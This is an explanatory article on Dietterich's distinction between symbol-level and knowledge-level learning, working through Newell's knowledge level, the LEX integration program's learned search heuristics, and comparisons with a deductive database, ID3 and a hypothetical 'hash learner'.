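# Learning that changes a system's implementation but not its knowledge-level specification

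## Describing a system by what it knows

Symbol-level learning is learning that makes a computer system perform better without giving it any new knowledge. Thomas Dietterich named it in *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986). He argued that some machine learning programs of the time, such as the calculus program LEX, improved with practice while a correct description of what they knew stayed the same.

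Dietterich took his sense of "knowledge" from Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, who proposed it in August 1980 in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The address was published in 1981 as *The Knowledge Level*. If "knowledge" instead meant whatever a program has in its memory, Dietterich's claim would sound odd, since a program that learns must store something.

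### Levels of description

A computer has several correct descriptions. An electrical engineer can describe it as voltages and currents, a logic designer as bits that pass through registers, and a programmer as data structures and the operations on them. Newell treated these as levels in a hierarchy. Each level has a medium that the system processes, components that do the processing, rules for assembling the components, and laws that determine how the assembled system behaves. A programmer doesn't need circuit theory, because the program level can be described without reference to lower levels. The program level also reduces to the level below it, so anything a program does can also be described as operations on bits.

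Something at one level can be represented in several ways at the level below, and one lower-level representation can mean several things at the level above. Basden's retrospective *The Knowledge Level* (2001), which borrows Newell's title, gives the letter "a" as an example. Its bit pattern is 01100001 in ASCII and 10000001 in EBCDIC, an IBM code. The pattern 01100001 can also stand for the number 97. If an engineer switched a machine from one code to the other, a programmer who looked only at the letters would notice nothing.

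Programmers work at the symbol level, where a description sets out a system's data structures and the processes that work on them. Newell proposed another level directly above it, the knowledge level, where the system is an agent consisting of a body that can act, goals and knowledge. The description contains nothing about how the agent holds its knowledge or computes with it. People constantly describe one another this way. Someone who expects a friend at a restaurant, because the friend knows where it is and said she would come, has made a prediction without any theory of her brain. Machines can be described this way too. Basden remarks that one can say Prospector, a program for mineral exploration, found molybdenum deposits (knowledge level) or that it used probabilistic reasoning (symbol level).

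Researchers who study language models often use a different set of levels, which comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses to solve the problem, and their physical realisation. Marr's top level is the closest to Newell's knowledge level. The word "implementation" can cause confusion, because Marr used it only for the physical level, whereas Dietterich used it for everything beneath the knowledge level, including the choice of algorithm. Dietterich's wider sense is the relevant one for symbol-level learning.

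### Rationality and knowledge

Behaviour at the knowledge level is governed by the principle of rationality, under which an agent that knows an action leads to one of its goals will select that action. In Newell's scheme, selecting an action only adds it to a set of candidates, so if two actions both lead to the goal, both are selected. An agent with two goals prefers actions that serve both, so its candidates are the actions that appear in both goals' sets.

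Further rules can narrow the choice, but Newell held that no collection of them would settle every case. He cited Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. One door hides a tiger, and the other hides a beautiful rival whom he will marry if he opens it. An observer who knew everything the princess knows and wants still could not tell which door she chose. Newell therefore called the knowledge level radically incomplete. Whole ranges of behaviour can be described only at the symbol level.

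Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. This reverses the usual order of first finding a stored fact and then using it to explain the behaviour. Newell defined knowledge this way because no finite store could hold everything a capable agent knows. A good chess player, for example, can answer an unlimited number of questions about a position, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were gone. The player produces these answers on demand from a finite stock of structures.

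Newell's slogan was that a representation is knowledge plus access. Access takes time and memory, so some parts of an agent's knowledge are harder to reach than others. On this account, a system's access can improve while its knowledge stays the same. Newell was explicit that a system still has a fact even when extracting it takes too long. When programmers say that a chess program cannot avoid a draw because it does not know about repeated positions, they mean, on his reading, that the program would never find the right move with its present processes and data, however long it ran. A program that would find the move after a thousand years has the knowledge but is too slow.

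Newell thought that the knowledge level exists in nature, as the circuit level does, and he considered this a scientific claim that could turn out to be false. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a similar idea, the "intentional stance", but treated it as a point of view that an observer adopts. Basden argues that Newell's theory would be incoherent if the knowledge level didn't exist in nature. Dietterich's argument doesn't require it to exist in nature, because he uses the knowledge level only to predict what a system will do.

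To predict what a system will do, the observer must still decide what goals and knowledge to attribute to it. Dietterich suggested that an observer who wrote the program start with the facts and goals that went into it, though he warned that other facts often get in by accident. For someone else's program, or a person, the observer has to form a theory. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) similarly proposes working out what current AI systems take to be true and what they aim at. He would attribute simple versions of both even to a thermostat, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. However, Chalmers wants to find these states mainly by examining a system's internal mechanisms, while Newell's observer works from the agent's surroundings and from goals inferred from its behaviour.

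### The monkey and the bananas

Dietterich showed how such a prediction works with an old puzzle from AI research. A monkey is in a room with a chair and a bunch of bananas, which hangs from the ceiling out of reach. The observer argues as follows:

1. The monkey is perfectly rational.
2. Its goal is to eat bananas.
3. It can push the chair anywhere in the room, climb on it, grasp bananas and eat them.
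4. It knows that it can do these things.
5. It knows where the bananas are, that there is a chair, and that from the top of the chair it could grasp them.
6. It therefore knows that it will reach its goal if it pushes the chair under the bananas, climbs up, grasps them and eats.
7. By the principle of rationality, this sequence is one that the monkey might carry out.

Lines 1 to 5 are assumptions. Line 6 introduces a plan of four actions, which none of the earlier lines mentions. To derive line 6, Dietterich needed an axiom he called knowledge closure, under which an agent that knows a set of facts *F* also knows every fact that follows from *F* by deduction. These facts make up the deductive closure of *F*. The success of the plan follows from the separate facts about the chair, the bananas and the monkey's abilities, so it is in their deductive closure, and by the axiom the monkey knows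 that the plan will succeed.

The conclusion in line 7 is weak because the argument does not rule out other sequences that might also end with the monkey eating bananas. The conclusion also depends on the goals that the observer has ascribed to the monkey. A monkey that dislikes bananas will probably leave them alone, but it may fetch them to please a friend who likes them. An observer who sees only the chair move cannot tell whether the monkey is hungry or wants to please a friend.

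The seven lines do not describe what happens inside the monkey's head. One monkey might already have line 6 in memory, while another might work it out from lines 4 and 5 when needed. A third might have nothing inside it that corresponds to any of the lines, and just follow a fixed routine of pushing, climbing and grasping. If all three get the bananas, the prediction is correct for all three. Dietterich treats these differences as implementation details, which a knowledge-level description leaves out.

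He limited this point to the behaviour in question, and the limit matters. If the bananas are hung in another corner, a monkey whose routine always ends at the old spot fails to reach them, while a monkey that reasons pushes the chair to the new corner. An observer who had watched both trials would ascribe less knowledge to the monkey with the routine.

### Specifications that no machine can meet

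A knowledge-level description leaves the implementation open, so a designer can write one before any implementation exists and use it as a specification of correct behaviour. The designer lists the goals and knowledge the finished system should act on, and any program that acts accordingly is correct, however it arrives at its actions.

Most of these specifications are impossible to implement in full, and Dietterich traced the difficulty to line 6. A real monkey needs time to carry out the deduction or memory to store the result. A plan of four actions requires little of either. He then considered an ideal chess player that aims to win every game and is given only the starting position and the legal moves. Because chess involves no chance or hidden information, these facts determine the outcome of every possible line of play. By deductive closure, the ideal player knows all these outcomes,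 and it knows how to win from any position where it can force a win. It therefore plays perfectly as soon as it has the rules, but no person or computer could carry out the necessary computation.

Dietterich also pictured the ideal as the Advice Taker, a reasoning program that John McCarthy described in 1958, but with infinite time and memory. It would start from some facts and goals, deduce everything that follows from them, and choose its actions from the result. Describing a program at the knowledge level means treating it as if it worked this way. Newell granted that no human knows all the consequences of a set of axioms, and both men called the knowledge level an approximation. Dietterich kept it as a standard for measuring the systems that people can build.

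Those systems commonly find their answers by search. Breadth-first search tries every step that the rules allow, then every sequence of two steps, then every sequence of three, until a sequence solves the problem. If a solution exists and the number of possible steps at each point is finite, the search will find one, given enough time and memory. The number of sequences grows quickly with their length. With ten possible steps at each point, finding a solution six steps long may take as many as 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,110 tries.

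A heuristic is a rule that tells a search which step to try first or which steps to skip. Suppose heuristics cut the ten steps at each point to two, at least one of which is always on the way to the solution. The search then needs at most 126 tries. A knowledge-level description of either program would list the problem, the goal and the permitted steps, but not the number of tries, so the same description fits both.

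### Knowledge as a set of possible worlds

This account still depends partly on the symbol level, because a deductive closure is a set of sentences whose vocabulary someone has to choose. Dietterich removed this dependence by using possible worlds, an idea from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. A possible world is a complete way that things could be. An agent's knowledge corresponds to the set of worlds that its information does not rule out, and the agent knows something if it is true in all of those worlds.

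The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives a small example. Zoe cannot see her yard, which may or may not contain a hen and may or may not contain a dog, so there are four possible worlds. The hen always clucks, the dog never barks, and Zoe hears clucking. Her information rules out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds have a hen, so she knows there is one. Only one of them has a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

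Suppose one program stores Zoe's information as the sentence "there is a hen", and another stores two sentences, "if there is a dog, there is a hen" and "if there is no dog, there is a hen". Their memories differ, but both rule out the same two worlds, so the programs have the same knowledge. The earlier argument about the monkey still holds when we use worlds instead of sentences, because in first-order logic, the standard logic that Dietterich used, the sentences true in every remaining world are exactly those that can be deduced from the stored sentences.

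The textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* explains that an agent knows more when it considers fewer worlds possible. Someone in San Francisco who hears from a reliable source that it is sunny in London can discard every world in which it is raining there. Deduction never eliminates any worlds, because a consequence of what an agent already knows is true in every world the agent still considers possible. By this measure, a chess player who spends a year proving that a certain endgame is a win has the same knowledge at the end of the year as he had at the start.

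## How LEX moved from breadth-first to heuristic search

In the early 1980s, Tom Mitchell and his colleagues at Rutgers University built LEX, a program that learned through practice to solve integrals with less search. It worked on symbolic integration, in which the answer is a formula. LEX rewrote a problem one step at a time until no integral sign was left, as a student does by hand. It chose each step from a list of operators, which are rules for turning an expression into an equal one. One operator moves a constant outside the integral, another integrates by parts, and others replace a standard integral such as ∫ cos x dx with its known answer.

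Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, distinguishes the expressions to which LEX could validly apply an operator from the usually smaller set to which it could usefully apply it. A valid step keeps the mathematics correct, while a useful step also leads to a solution. LEX started with the conditions for validity and had to learn the conditions for usefulness, which were its heuristics.

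A valid step is not always useful for solving an integral such as ∫ 3x sin x dx. Integration by parts replaces ∫ u dv with uv − ∫ v du, and whoever uses it must decide which part of the expression to treat as u. Choosing u = 3x leaves the integral ∫ 3 cos x dx, which is easy. Choosing u = sin x is also valid, but it leaves ∫ (3x²/2) cos x dx, which is harder than the original problem.

### One round of practice

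Ellman lists four modules in LEX: a problem generator, a problem solver, a critic and a generaliser. The generator supplied a practice problem, and the solver searched forward from it, using the heuristics LEX had by then. At the start LEX had none, so the solver tried every valid step. Suppose it solved ∫ 3x sin x dx in three steps, by moving the 3 outside, integrating by parts with u = x, and replacing ∫ cos x dx with sin x. The answer is 3 sin x − 3x cos x + C.

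The critic then went through the search tree, a record of every step the solver had tried. It marked steps on the path to the solution as good examples of how to use their operators, and steps that left the path as candidates for bad examples. Sleeman, Langley and Mitchell argue in *Learning from Solution Paths* that judging steps becomes manageable once the program has a complete solution. Many earlier programs had tried to work out what was wrong with a path before they had solved the problem.

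A step off the solution path that the solver found may still be a good one. Langley (1984) illustrates this in *Learning to Search* with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. If the stack may end up on either of the two other pegs, the puzzle has two equally short solutions that begin with different moves. A solver that finds only one of them will treat the first move of the other as a mistake. The same thing can happen with ∫ 3x sin x dx. The solver could also have reached the answer in three steps by integrating by parts first, with u = 3x, then moving the 3 outside and replacing ∫ cos x dx as before.

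LEX therefore searched further before it labelled a step as bad. The solver tried to reach a solution from the state that the step had produced, within a limit based on the effort that the known solution had taken. In the example, this search can find the other three-step solution, so the critic has no reason to label integration by parts with u = 3x as bad. The step with u = sin x can also lead to the answer, because a second integration by parts can undo the first. But that route takes five steps, and a tight limit would stop the search before it reached the answer. The critic would then label the step as bad, which is correct if "useful" means lying on a shortest path.

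Langley's program, SAGE, skipped the extra search and treated every step off the path as bad. Sleeman and colleagues call this strategy optimistic and LEX's strategy cautious. The cautious strategy can still mislabel a step if the limit is too low, so they say the learning method must tolerate some wrong labels. They also suggest starting with a simple problem whose whole search tree the program can explore, which would make the labels more reliable.

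### From examples to a heuristic

The generaliser turned the critic's examples into heuristics. One good example, such as integrating x sin x by parts with u = x, is consistent with many rules. The narrowest would apply only to a product of x and a sine, and the broadest to any product of two functions. LEX kept all the rules that agreed with the examples so far, so it didn't have to pick one straight away. This set of rules is called a version space.

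The rules use a vocabulary that the programmers supplied as a tree of function types. *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Porter, 1983) gives an example tree in which functions divide into transcendental functions and polynomials. The transcendental functions divide into trigonometric functions (sine and cosine) and a group containing the exponential and the logarithm. The polynomials divide into monomials, such as x or 3x², and polynomials with several terms. Replacing a term in a rule with one above it in the tree makes the rule more general, and replacing it with one below makes the rule more specific.

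This ordering allowed LEX to store a version space without listing every rule in it. LEX kept only the most specific and the most general of the surviving rules, because any rule between them also survives. When one of the most specific rules failed to cover a good example, LEX generalized it by the smallest move up the tree that would cover the example. When one of the most general rules covered a bad example, LEX made it more specific by the smallest change that would exclude the example. LEX deleted any of the most specific rules that covered a bad example and any of the most general rules that failed to cover a good one. Porter points out that the method does not need to keep old examples and check each new rule against them.

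The table below works through the method for rules of the form "integrate by parts, where u is of type A and dv is a function of type B times dx". It shows each rule as a pair, with A first.

| Example | Label | Most specific rule | Most general rules | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sin x, with u = x | good | (monomial, sine) | (function, function) | 12 |
| x sin x, with u = sin x | bad | (monomial, sine) | (polynomial, function) and (function, transcendental) | 11 |
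| x cos x, with u = x | good | (monomial, trigonometric) | no change | 8 |
| x eˣ, with u = x | good | (monomial, transcendental) | no change | 5 |

After the first example, A can be monomial, polynomial or function, and B can be sine, trigonometric, transcendental or function, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 rules. The bad example eliminates only (function, function), the one rule that allows u to be a sine and the rest a monomial. Two rules replace it as the most general, and one of them allows any function for u but requires the rest to be transcendental. Dietterich's example of a heuristic that LEX could learn has much the same form: apply the operator only to a product of some function of x and a transcendental function of x.

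LEX could use a heuristic before it had finished learning it. Sleeman and colleagues explain that the solver could calculate what proportion of the surviving rules covered a possible step. After the third example in the table, all eight rules cover x cos x with u = x, but only five cover x eˣ with u = x. The heuristic therefore has stronger support for x cos x.

The same proportions show which practice problem would be most informative. Another good example with x cos x would eliminate nothing, since all eight rules already cover it. The integral ∫ x eˣ dx divides the rules five to three, so the critic's label will eliminate some of them either way. The step works, so the five rules that cover it survive.

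The method runs into trouble if the next problem is ∫ x ln x dx. All five rules cover the step with u = x, but the easy solution takes u = ln x. Labeling the u = x step bad would therefore eliminate all five rules. This happens because the vocabulary tree has no term that covers the sine, the cosine and the exponential without also covering the logarithm. Porter's account assumes that the vocabulary can express the right rule and that the labels contain no errors. Dietterich mentions later work by Paul Utgoff, one of LEX's developers, on how a program can gradually relax such restrictions when they prove too strong.

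The cycle also depends on the solver finding some solutions before it has any heuristics. If the search space is too large for it to find any, the critic has nothing to label. Sleeman and colleagues suggest giving the program easier problems first, or supplying worked solutions or intermediate goals for the harder ones.

### How much search a heuristic saves

Ellman writes that the learned conditions limited the number of states the solver created, which sped up the search and let the solver handle a wider range of problems. Langley classifies LEX among programs that practise on one set of problems and are tested on different ones of similar difficulty. LEX therefore needed rules that carried over to new integrals, because stored answers to old ones would not have been enough.

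A simple calculation shows how large the savings can be. Suppose that five operators apply at every state and that the shortest solution takes six steps. Breadth-first search may then have to generate

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,530 states.

If heuristics leave two operators at each state, and at least one always leads toward a six-step solution, the maximum falls to 126, as in the earlier example.

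These totals are upper limits, because the solution may turn up early in the last layer. Both searches must complete the first five layers before reaching a solution, so the unguided search generates at least 3,906 states and the guided search at least 63. The saving increases with the length of the solution. The heuristics reduce the maximum by a factor of 155 at six steps and almost 6,000 at ten.

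A faster search can also solve more problems in practice. If the computer has room for 1,000 states, the unguided search is guaranteed to find any solution of up to four steps, which takes at most 780 states. The guided search is guaranteed to find any solution of up to eight steps, which takes at most 510. A user would see the program solve integrals it had previously failed on, and might well conclude that it had learned new mathematics.

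### Why Dietterich said LEX knew nothing new

Dietterich's argument against that conclusion begins by supposing that LEX's goal is to print correct solutions to integration problems. Its designers built it for this task, and practice doesn't change that goal.

He then attributes to LEX knowledge of all the standard integration operators, including what each one does to an expression and when it is valid. Practice adds nothing to this knowledge. A heuristic for integration by parts narrows the cases in which the solver uses the operator, but the operator still turns the same expressions into the same results.

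The argument next uses knowledge closure, the axiom that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. A solution to an integral is a sequence of operators that ends in an expression without an integral sign. Whether a sequence does so follows from what each operator does. By the axiom, LEX knows how to solve every solvable integral, just as the ideal chess player knows how to win from every winning position. "Solvable" has to mean solvable with LEX's operators. For example, ∫ e^(−x²) dx has no answer in terms of the standard functions, so no search could find one.

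This argument does not depend on heuristics, so it applies to LEX both before and after training. The axiom also covers the content of the heuristics, if they are correct. For example, the operators imply that integrating x sin x by parts with u = x leads to a solution, so by the axiom LEX knew this before it had solved anything. Dietterich finds support for this in LEX's successor, LEX2, which could deduce its heuristics by reasoning backward from a solution. That deduction is possible only if the solver already contains the information in the heuristics.

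According to Dietterich, the only remaining difference is speed. He describes training as a reimplementation of LEX that turned it from a breadth-first problem solver into a heuristically guided one. More generally, he calls symbol-level learning "correctness-preserving program improvement", as when a programmer replaces a slow program with a fast one that does the same job.

His example of such a change is sorting a list of numbers. A naive program generates every possible ordering of the list and tests whether each one is in ascending order. Ten different numbers have 3,628,800 orderings. A programmer can improve this by building part of the test into the generator, so that the program finds the smallest number, puts it first, and generates orderings only of the rest. If the program repeats this on the rest of the list until every number is placed, it is doing selection sort, a standard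 method that needs only 45 comparisons for ten numbers. The two programs print the same list, and a user could tell them apart only by how long they took. LEX made this kind of improvement through practice, without a programmer.

Ellman, unlike Dietterich, says that LEX's solver used best-first search, which always continues from the state that looks most promising. The argument holds whichever of them is right, as long as the untrained solver would eventually reach every solution. For example, a best-first search that ranks states by how few steps they took to reach behaves like breadth-first search.

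The argument is weaker for the heuristics. LEX generalised from a limited number of examples, so its heuristics could be wrong. If a heuristic only determines which step comes first, an error slows the search but loses no solutions, as long as the search eventually returns to the other steps. But Dietterich's sample heuristic restricts an operator to certain expressions, which removes the other steps altogether. With heuristics like this, his conclusion holds only if every integral that LEX could solve before training still has at least one solution that the heuristics allow.

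Dietterich's conclusion also applies only to LEX as a whole. He accepts that the critic, the generaliser and the heuristics, treated as a separate subsystem, gain knowledge as LEX runs.

### What stays constant

Training changes the order in which LEX tries steps, the number of states it generates, and the time and memory it needs. If the heuristics are sound, the goal, the operators, and the set of integrals that LEX could solve with unlimited time and memory stay the same.

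The output can change as well. The two three-step solutions to ∫ 3x sin x dx give the same formula, but a program that prints its working would print different lines for each. Sometimes the final formulas also differ. Integrating sin x cos x with the substitution u = sin x gives ½ sin² x, while u = cos x gives −½ cos² x. Both are correct because they differ only by the constant ½, and an indefinite integral is defined only up to a constant. LEX might print one formula before training and the other afterwards if its heuristics led it to use a different substitution.

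Dietterich's description permits any derivation that ends in a correct solution, because the principle of rationality selects every action that leads to the goal. The description does not predict which of these derivations LEX will print. LEX's behaviour is therefore the same before and after training only in the sense that it meets the specification "print a correct solution" both times.

A stricter specification could give a different result. Suppose the goal is to print the shortest derivation. The breadth-first solver always does this, because it tries all the shorter sequences before any longer one. The trained solver may fail, since a heuristic can remove the shortest derivation and leave a longer correct one. An observer who attributed this goal to LEX would then say that training had made it worse. Dietterich's choice of goal is reasonable, because most users of an integration program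 need only a correct formula. But a teacher who wanted students to copy LEX's working might care which derivation it printed.

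## Tests for whether a system has gained knowledge

When Dietterich argued that LEX had learned without gaining knowledge, most machine learning researchers used Herbert Simon's definition of learning, which didn't distinguish learning that adds knowledge from learning that doesn't. In 1983 Simon defined learning as adaptive change that lets a system do the same task, or others of the same kind, more efficiently and effectively the next time. *A review of learning* (Kocabas, 1991) gives another version of Simon's definition, which adds that the change should be more or less irreversible. LEX meets both versions because it finds solutions with less search after practice. So does a database that can answer more questions after a user enters a new fact.

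Simon's definition also requires a task on which to measure improvement, so it leaves out learning that serves no particular task. Simon called it only partially satisfactory. Dietterich thought researchers had defined learning by performance to avoid talking about knowledge, and that Newell's work made this unnecessary. An observer could describe what a system knows at two times and compare the descriptions.

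### Comparing two descriptions

Let K1 be the knowledge that an observer attributes to a system at one time, and K2 the knowledge that the observer attributes to it later. In 1986 Dietterich said that a system shows knowledge-level learning if K2 exceeds K1, which requires two things:

- If K1 settles whether a sentence is true or false, K2 settles it too.
- K2 settles at least one sentence that K1 leaves open.

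"Settles" here means that the answer follows by deduction, though the answer itself may change. A system that used to believe Homer was Roman, and now believes he was Greek, had an answer to "Was Homer Roman?" both times. It has learned at the knowledge level only if it also settles a new question. Dietterich also excluded forgetting, where K1 exceeds K2, and shifts in which each description settles something that the other leaves open.

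In symbol-level learning, performance improves while K2 stays the same as K1. Dietterich added another property to complete his classification, because an observer can predict what some systems will come to know but not others. He called a system deductively describable at the knowledge level if an observer can describe and predict its behaviour as deduction from a set of sentences that do not mention its internal symbols. These sentences may be about integrals or mortality, but not about the length of a stored rule.

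### LEX, a database and ID3

LEX is deductively describable, since an observer who knows the integration operators can predict that it will print correct solutions. Training doesn't change that description, so LEX is a symbol-level learner.

A deductive database answers questions by deduction from the facts and rules users enter. Suppose a user enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. The program answers yes to "Is Socrates mortal?" and no to "Is Homer mortal?" Dietterich reads this "no" as "I don't know", because it means only that the program found no proof. If the user then enters that Homer is a man, the program answers that Homer is mortal. Its knowledge after this entry, K2, settles a question that its earlier knowledge, K1, left open, and still settles everything K1 did. In terms of possible worlds, the new entry rules out those in which Homer is not a man.

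An observer who sees what the user types can predict all of these answers. Dietterich called this deductive knowledge-level learning. He acknowledged that people don't usually think of databases as learning systems, but the example shows that a system limited to deduction can gain knowledge only by receiving facts from outside.

ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan, learns to classify objects from examples. In Dietterich's illustration, each object is red or black, small or large, and a circle or a square, and ID3 must classify it as pretty or ugly. The user first presents a small red square labelled pretty. ID3 infers that everything is pretty, so it classifies a large black circle as pretty although it has been given no example of one. The user then presents a large black square labelled ugly. ID3 now classifies red things as pretty and black things, including the same large black circle, as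 ugly. Size would have separated the two examples just as well as colour, so ID3's choice of colour was arbitrary.

No deductive description can predict both answers about the circle. Let K be any starting knowledge an observer might attribute to ID3, let E1 and E2 be the two examples, and let P be the sentence "the large black circle is pretty". If ID3 reached its first answer by deduction, P follows from K and E1. Adding a premise never removes a deductive conclusion, so P also follows from K, E1 and E2. Yet after E2, ID3 classifies the circle as ugly. Dietterich shows that an observer can explain the first answer by attributing to ID3 the belief that either everything is pretty or everything is ugly, but E2 contradicts this belief.

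The observer has to look at the symbol level to predict ID3's answers. ID3 stores what it has learned as a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in class labels. It prefers the smallest tree that fits the examples, and researchers call such a preference a bias. After one example, a tree with no tests is enough. After two, ID3 needs one test, and it happens to choose colour. Dietterich called this kind of learning nondeductive knowledge-level learning.

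| System | What happens | Does it gain knowledge? | Can an observer predict its behaviour from its knowledge? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEX | It practises on integrals | No | Yes | Symbol-level learning |
| Deductive database | A user enters that Homer is a man | Yes | Yes | Deductive knowledge-level learning |
| ID3 | A user presents labelled examples | Yes | No | Nondeductive knowledge-level learning |

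The ID3 example comes from Dietterich's later work. In 1986 his main example of inductive learning was AQ11, which also learned rules from examples, and his argument about it was less decisive. In a small case, an observer could predict AQ11's rule by attributing a suitable prior belief to it. Dietterich replied that each new application would require new prior beliefs. AQ11 had learned to diagnose 15 soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants, so the observer would have to attribute prior beliefs about soybeans to it, which Dietterich considered absurd. He conjectured that no single set of beliefs about the world could replace biases such as a preference for simple rules.

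Benjamin Grosof pointed out an exception to him. If a program can express only a finite number of rules, the observer can attribute to it the belief that one of them is correct. Each example then eliminates some candidates by deduction, as in the earlier table of twelve candidate rules for integration by parts. But LEX's language for writing heuristics allowed an infinite number of rules, so the exception doesn't apply to LEX itself.

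Kocabas uses the same labels differently, sorting learning methods by the terms needed to describe them. He puts explanation-based generalisation, which turns the proof that one example fits a concept into a general rule, at the knowledge level. He puts neural networks at a "device level" below the symbol level. By Dietterich's test, explanation-based generalisation adds no knowledge, while a neural network can gain knowledge from examples.

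### What a program would do with unlimited time

In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich later rewrote the whole argument to correct what he called the "imprecision and confusion" of the 1986 paper. He changed both how an observer attributes knowledge and how to test whether behaviour is predictable.

An observer who watches a program briefly will probably underestimate what it knows, because the program meets only a few situations and may act before it has considered all its knowledge. Dietterich therefore attributed knowledge to a program based on what it would do if it had unlimited time and memory before each action, an idea he called computational closure. Nobody can run a program forever, but someone who inspects the code can often work out whether more time would change the program's choice.

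A system's computational closure contains everything its processes could produce given unlimited time, which can be less than its deductive closure. Suppose a database contains the sentences "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", but its program can only look up stored sentences and cannot combine them. "Socrates is mortal" is in the deductive closure of the two sentences, so by the 1986 account the database knows it. By the new definition the database doesn't know it, because the program would never produce that answer, however long it ran. The new definition still ignores how fast a program is.

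The two definitions give the same result for the untrained LEX. If a bad heuristic later removes every path to some solution, LEX's knowledge at computational closure changes.

Dietterich also replaced deductive describability with predictability. A system is predictable at the knowledge level if an observer can use the principle of rationality to predict its behaviour. This test depends only on the system's behaviour, so the observer doesn't have to decide whether an internal data structure is true or whether an internal step counts as induction. LEX uses induction to form its heuristics, but its behaviour as a whole is predictable.

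The observer has to make the prediction before the behaviour occurs, because afterwards they can always find some set of goals and beliefs that makes the behaviour rational. Often there are several, as with the monkey that pushed the chair, and Dietterich notes that observers choose between them using their own knowledge of what is plausible.

The rewritten test for learning is looser because K2 now only has to differ from K1, though Dietterich says it should "preferably" be larger. ID3 needs this looser test to count as knowledge-level learning. After the first example, ID3's rule implies that an object in a closed box is pretty, whatever its colour. After the second example, the answer depends on the colour, so the rule no longer settles whether the object is pretty. But the new rule does settle that objects are pretty exactly when they are red, which the old rule left open. Each rule settles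 something that the other doesn't, so this is not knowledge-level learning under a strict reading of the 1986 definition.

### Whether a system can learn without input

Under these definitions, Dietterich claimed that a system learns at the knowledge level if and only if it receives input from its environment and that input changes its behaviour. Input changes a system's behaviour if the system would have behaved differently without it, or with some other input.

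To argue that a system needs input to gain knowledge, he considered a program that receives none. An observer lets the program run to computational closure and attributes knowledge to it. If the observer repeats the procedure a year later, the program will reach the same result, because its computation is deterministic. It may reach that result sooner because it has stored some intermediate results, but this is only symbol-level learning. Input that has no effect on behaviour can't add knowledge either, because the observer attributes knowledge on the basis of behaviour.

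In 1986 Dietterich had reached the opposite conclusion about input, using an imaginary program called the hash learner. It repeats the following steps:

1. Generate a string of random bits.
2. Try to read the string as a sentence of logic, and discard it if this fails.
3. Check whether the sentence is consistent with everything the program already believes.
4. If so, add it to the program's beliefs. Otherwise discard it.

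Suppose the hash learner has no beliefs about Homer. If it happens to generate "Homer is a man" first, it will accept that sentence and later reject "Homer is not a man". If it generates the second sentence first, it will do the reverse. The program gains beliefs as it runs, without receiving any input, and an observer cannot deduce which ones it will gain. Dietterich therefore classified it as a nondeductive knowledge-level learner. These beliefs may be false, but his definition measures knowledge by how many questions a system settles, whether or not it settles them correctly.

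He thought that a real program, Douglas Lenat's AM, had much in common with the hash learner. AM built a large system of mathematical concepts by modifying and combining the ones it had, with no input while it ran. Dietterich wrote in 1986 that AM had more knowledge when it finished than when it started. Kocabas reports that Lenat's own sign of learning was "synergy", meaning getting more knowledge out of a system than was put in.

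In a footnote to the rewritten chapter, Dietterich counts any genuine source of nondeterminism in a system, such as the time on the system clock, as an input. A hash learner that takes its bits from electrical noise therefore receives input and satisfies the claim.

Many programs instead use a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting number into a sequence that looks random. If the starting number is part of the program, all of the hash learner's future beliefs are determined before it runs. It receives no input, and by Dietterich's argument its knowledge never changes. Two hash learners could follow the same four steps and print similar lists of sentences, but only the one that uses electrical noise would learn at the knowledge level.

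The claim that a program cannot gain knowledge without input depends on how the program may use its unlimited time. If it may only answer questions from its present beliefs, the claim is false, because a hash learner with a pseudorandom generator will answer more questions on Tuesday than on Monday and so gain knowledge without input. For the claim to hold, the observer must also let the program finish all the learning it would ever do by itself before attributing any knowledge to it.

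On this broader reading, the hash learner knows that Homer is a man before it generates the sentence. This is much stranger than saying that LEX knew how to solve an integral before it searched for the solution, because the solution follows from operators that LEX already has. The hash learner believes nothing that implies "Homer is a man"; its generator will merely produce the sentence. The broader reading makes the claim true almost by definition, because "input" covers everything that the program's starting state does not determine, and a program without input can only do what its starting state determines.

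The other half of the claim, that input which changes behaviour is enough for learning, is also too broad. The input must change how the system responds to later inputs. When a user types an integral into LEX, the formula it prints depends on that integral, but LEX has not learned any calculus. Even when later responses do change, the system may have lost knowledge, as when a user deletes the fact that Homer is a man. Finding out whether a system has gained knowledge therefore still requires comparing K1 and K2.

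Input can also lead a system to believe something it could already generate. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990), in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, describe a system that believes dolphins are fish but can also construct the sentence "dolphins are mammals". When the system is told that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded, it can explain this if dolphins are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, so the example gives it a reason to believe the explanation. In the extreme case, a system could start with a generator for every possible piece of knowledge and believe none of it, and examples would determine what it came to believe. It would resemble the hash learner, except that it needs evidence before it accepts a sentence. With unlimited time it could generate every sentence, but it still wouldn't act on the ones it didn't believe, so it does not know them at computational closure.

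### Moving the boundary

All these verdicts depend on what the observer counts as the system. In the rewritten chapter, Dietterich defines a system as everything inside a chosen boundary, and its behaviour as the actions or information that cross the boundary outward. If the boundary surrounds all of LEX, only the finished solutions come out. The untrained problem solver could already produce these at computational closure, so LEX has gained no knowledge.

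If the observer draws the boundary around LEX's store of heuristics, the inputs are the examples from the critic and the outputs are judgements about whether to use an operator on a given expression. The store can produce these judgements only after training, so it has learned at the knowledge level. An observer outside LEX doesn't see this learning because the judgements go only to the problem solver. Dietterich treats a chess grandmaster the same way, by separating the rules of the game from a growing memory of good and bad positions.

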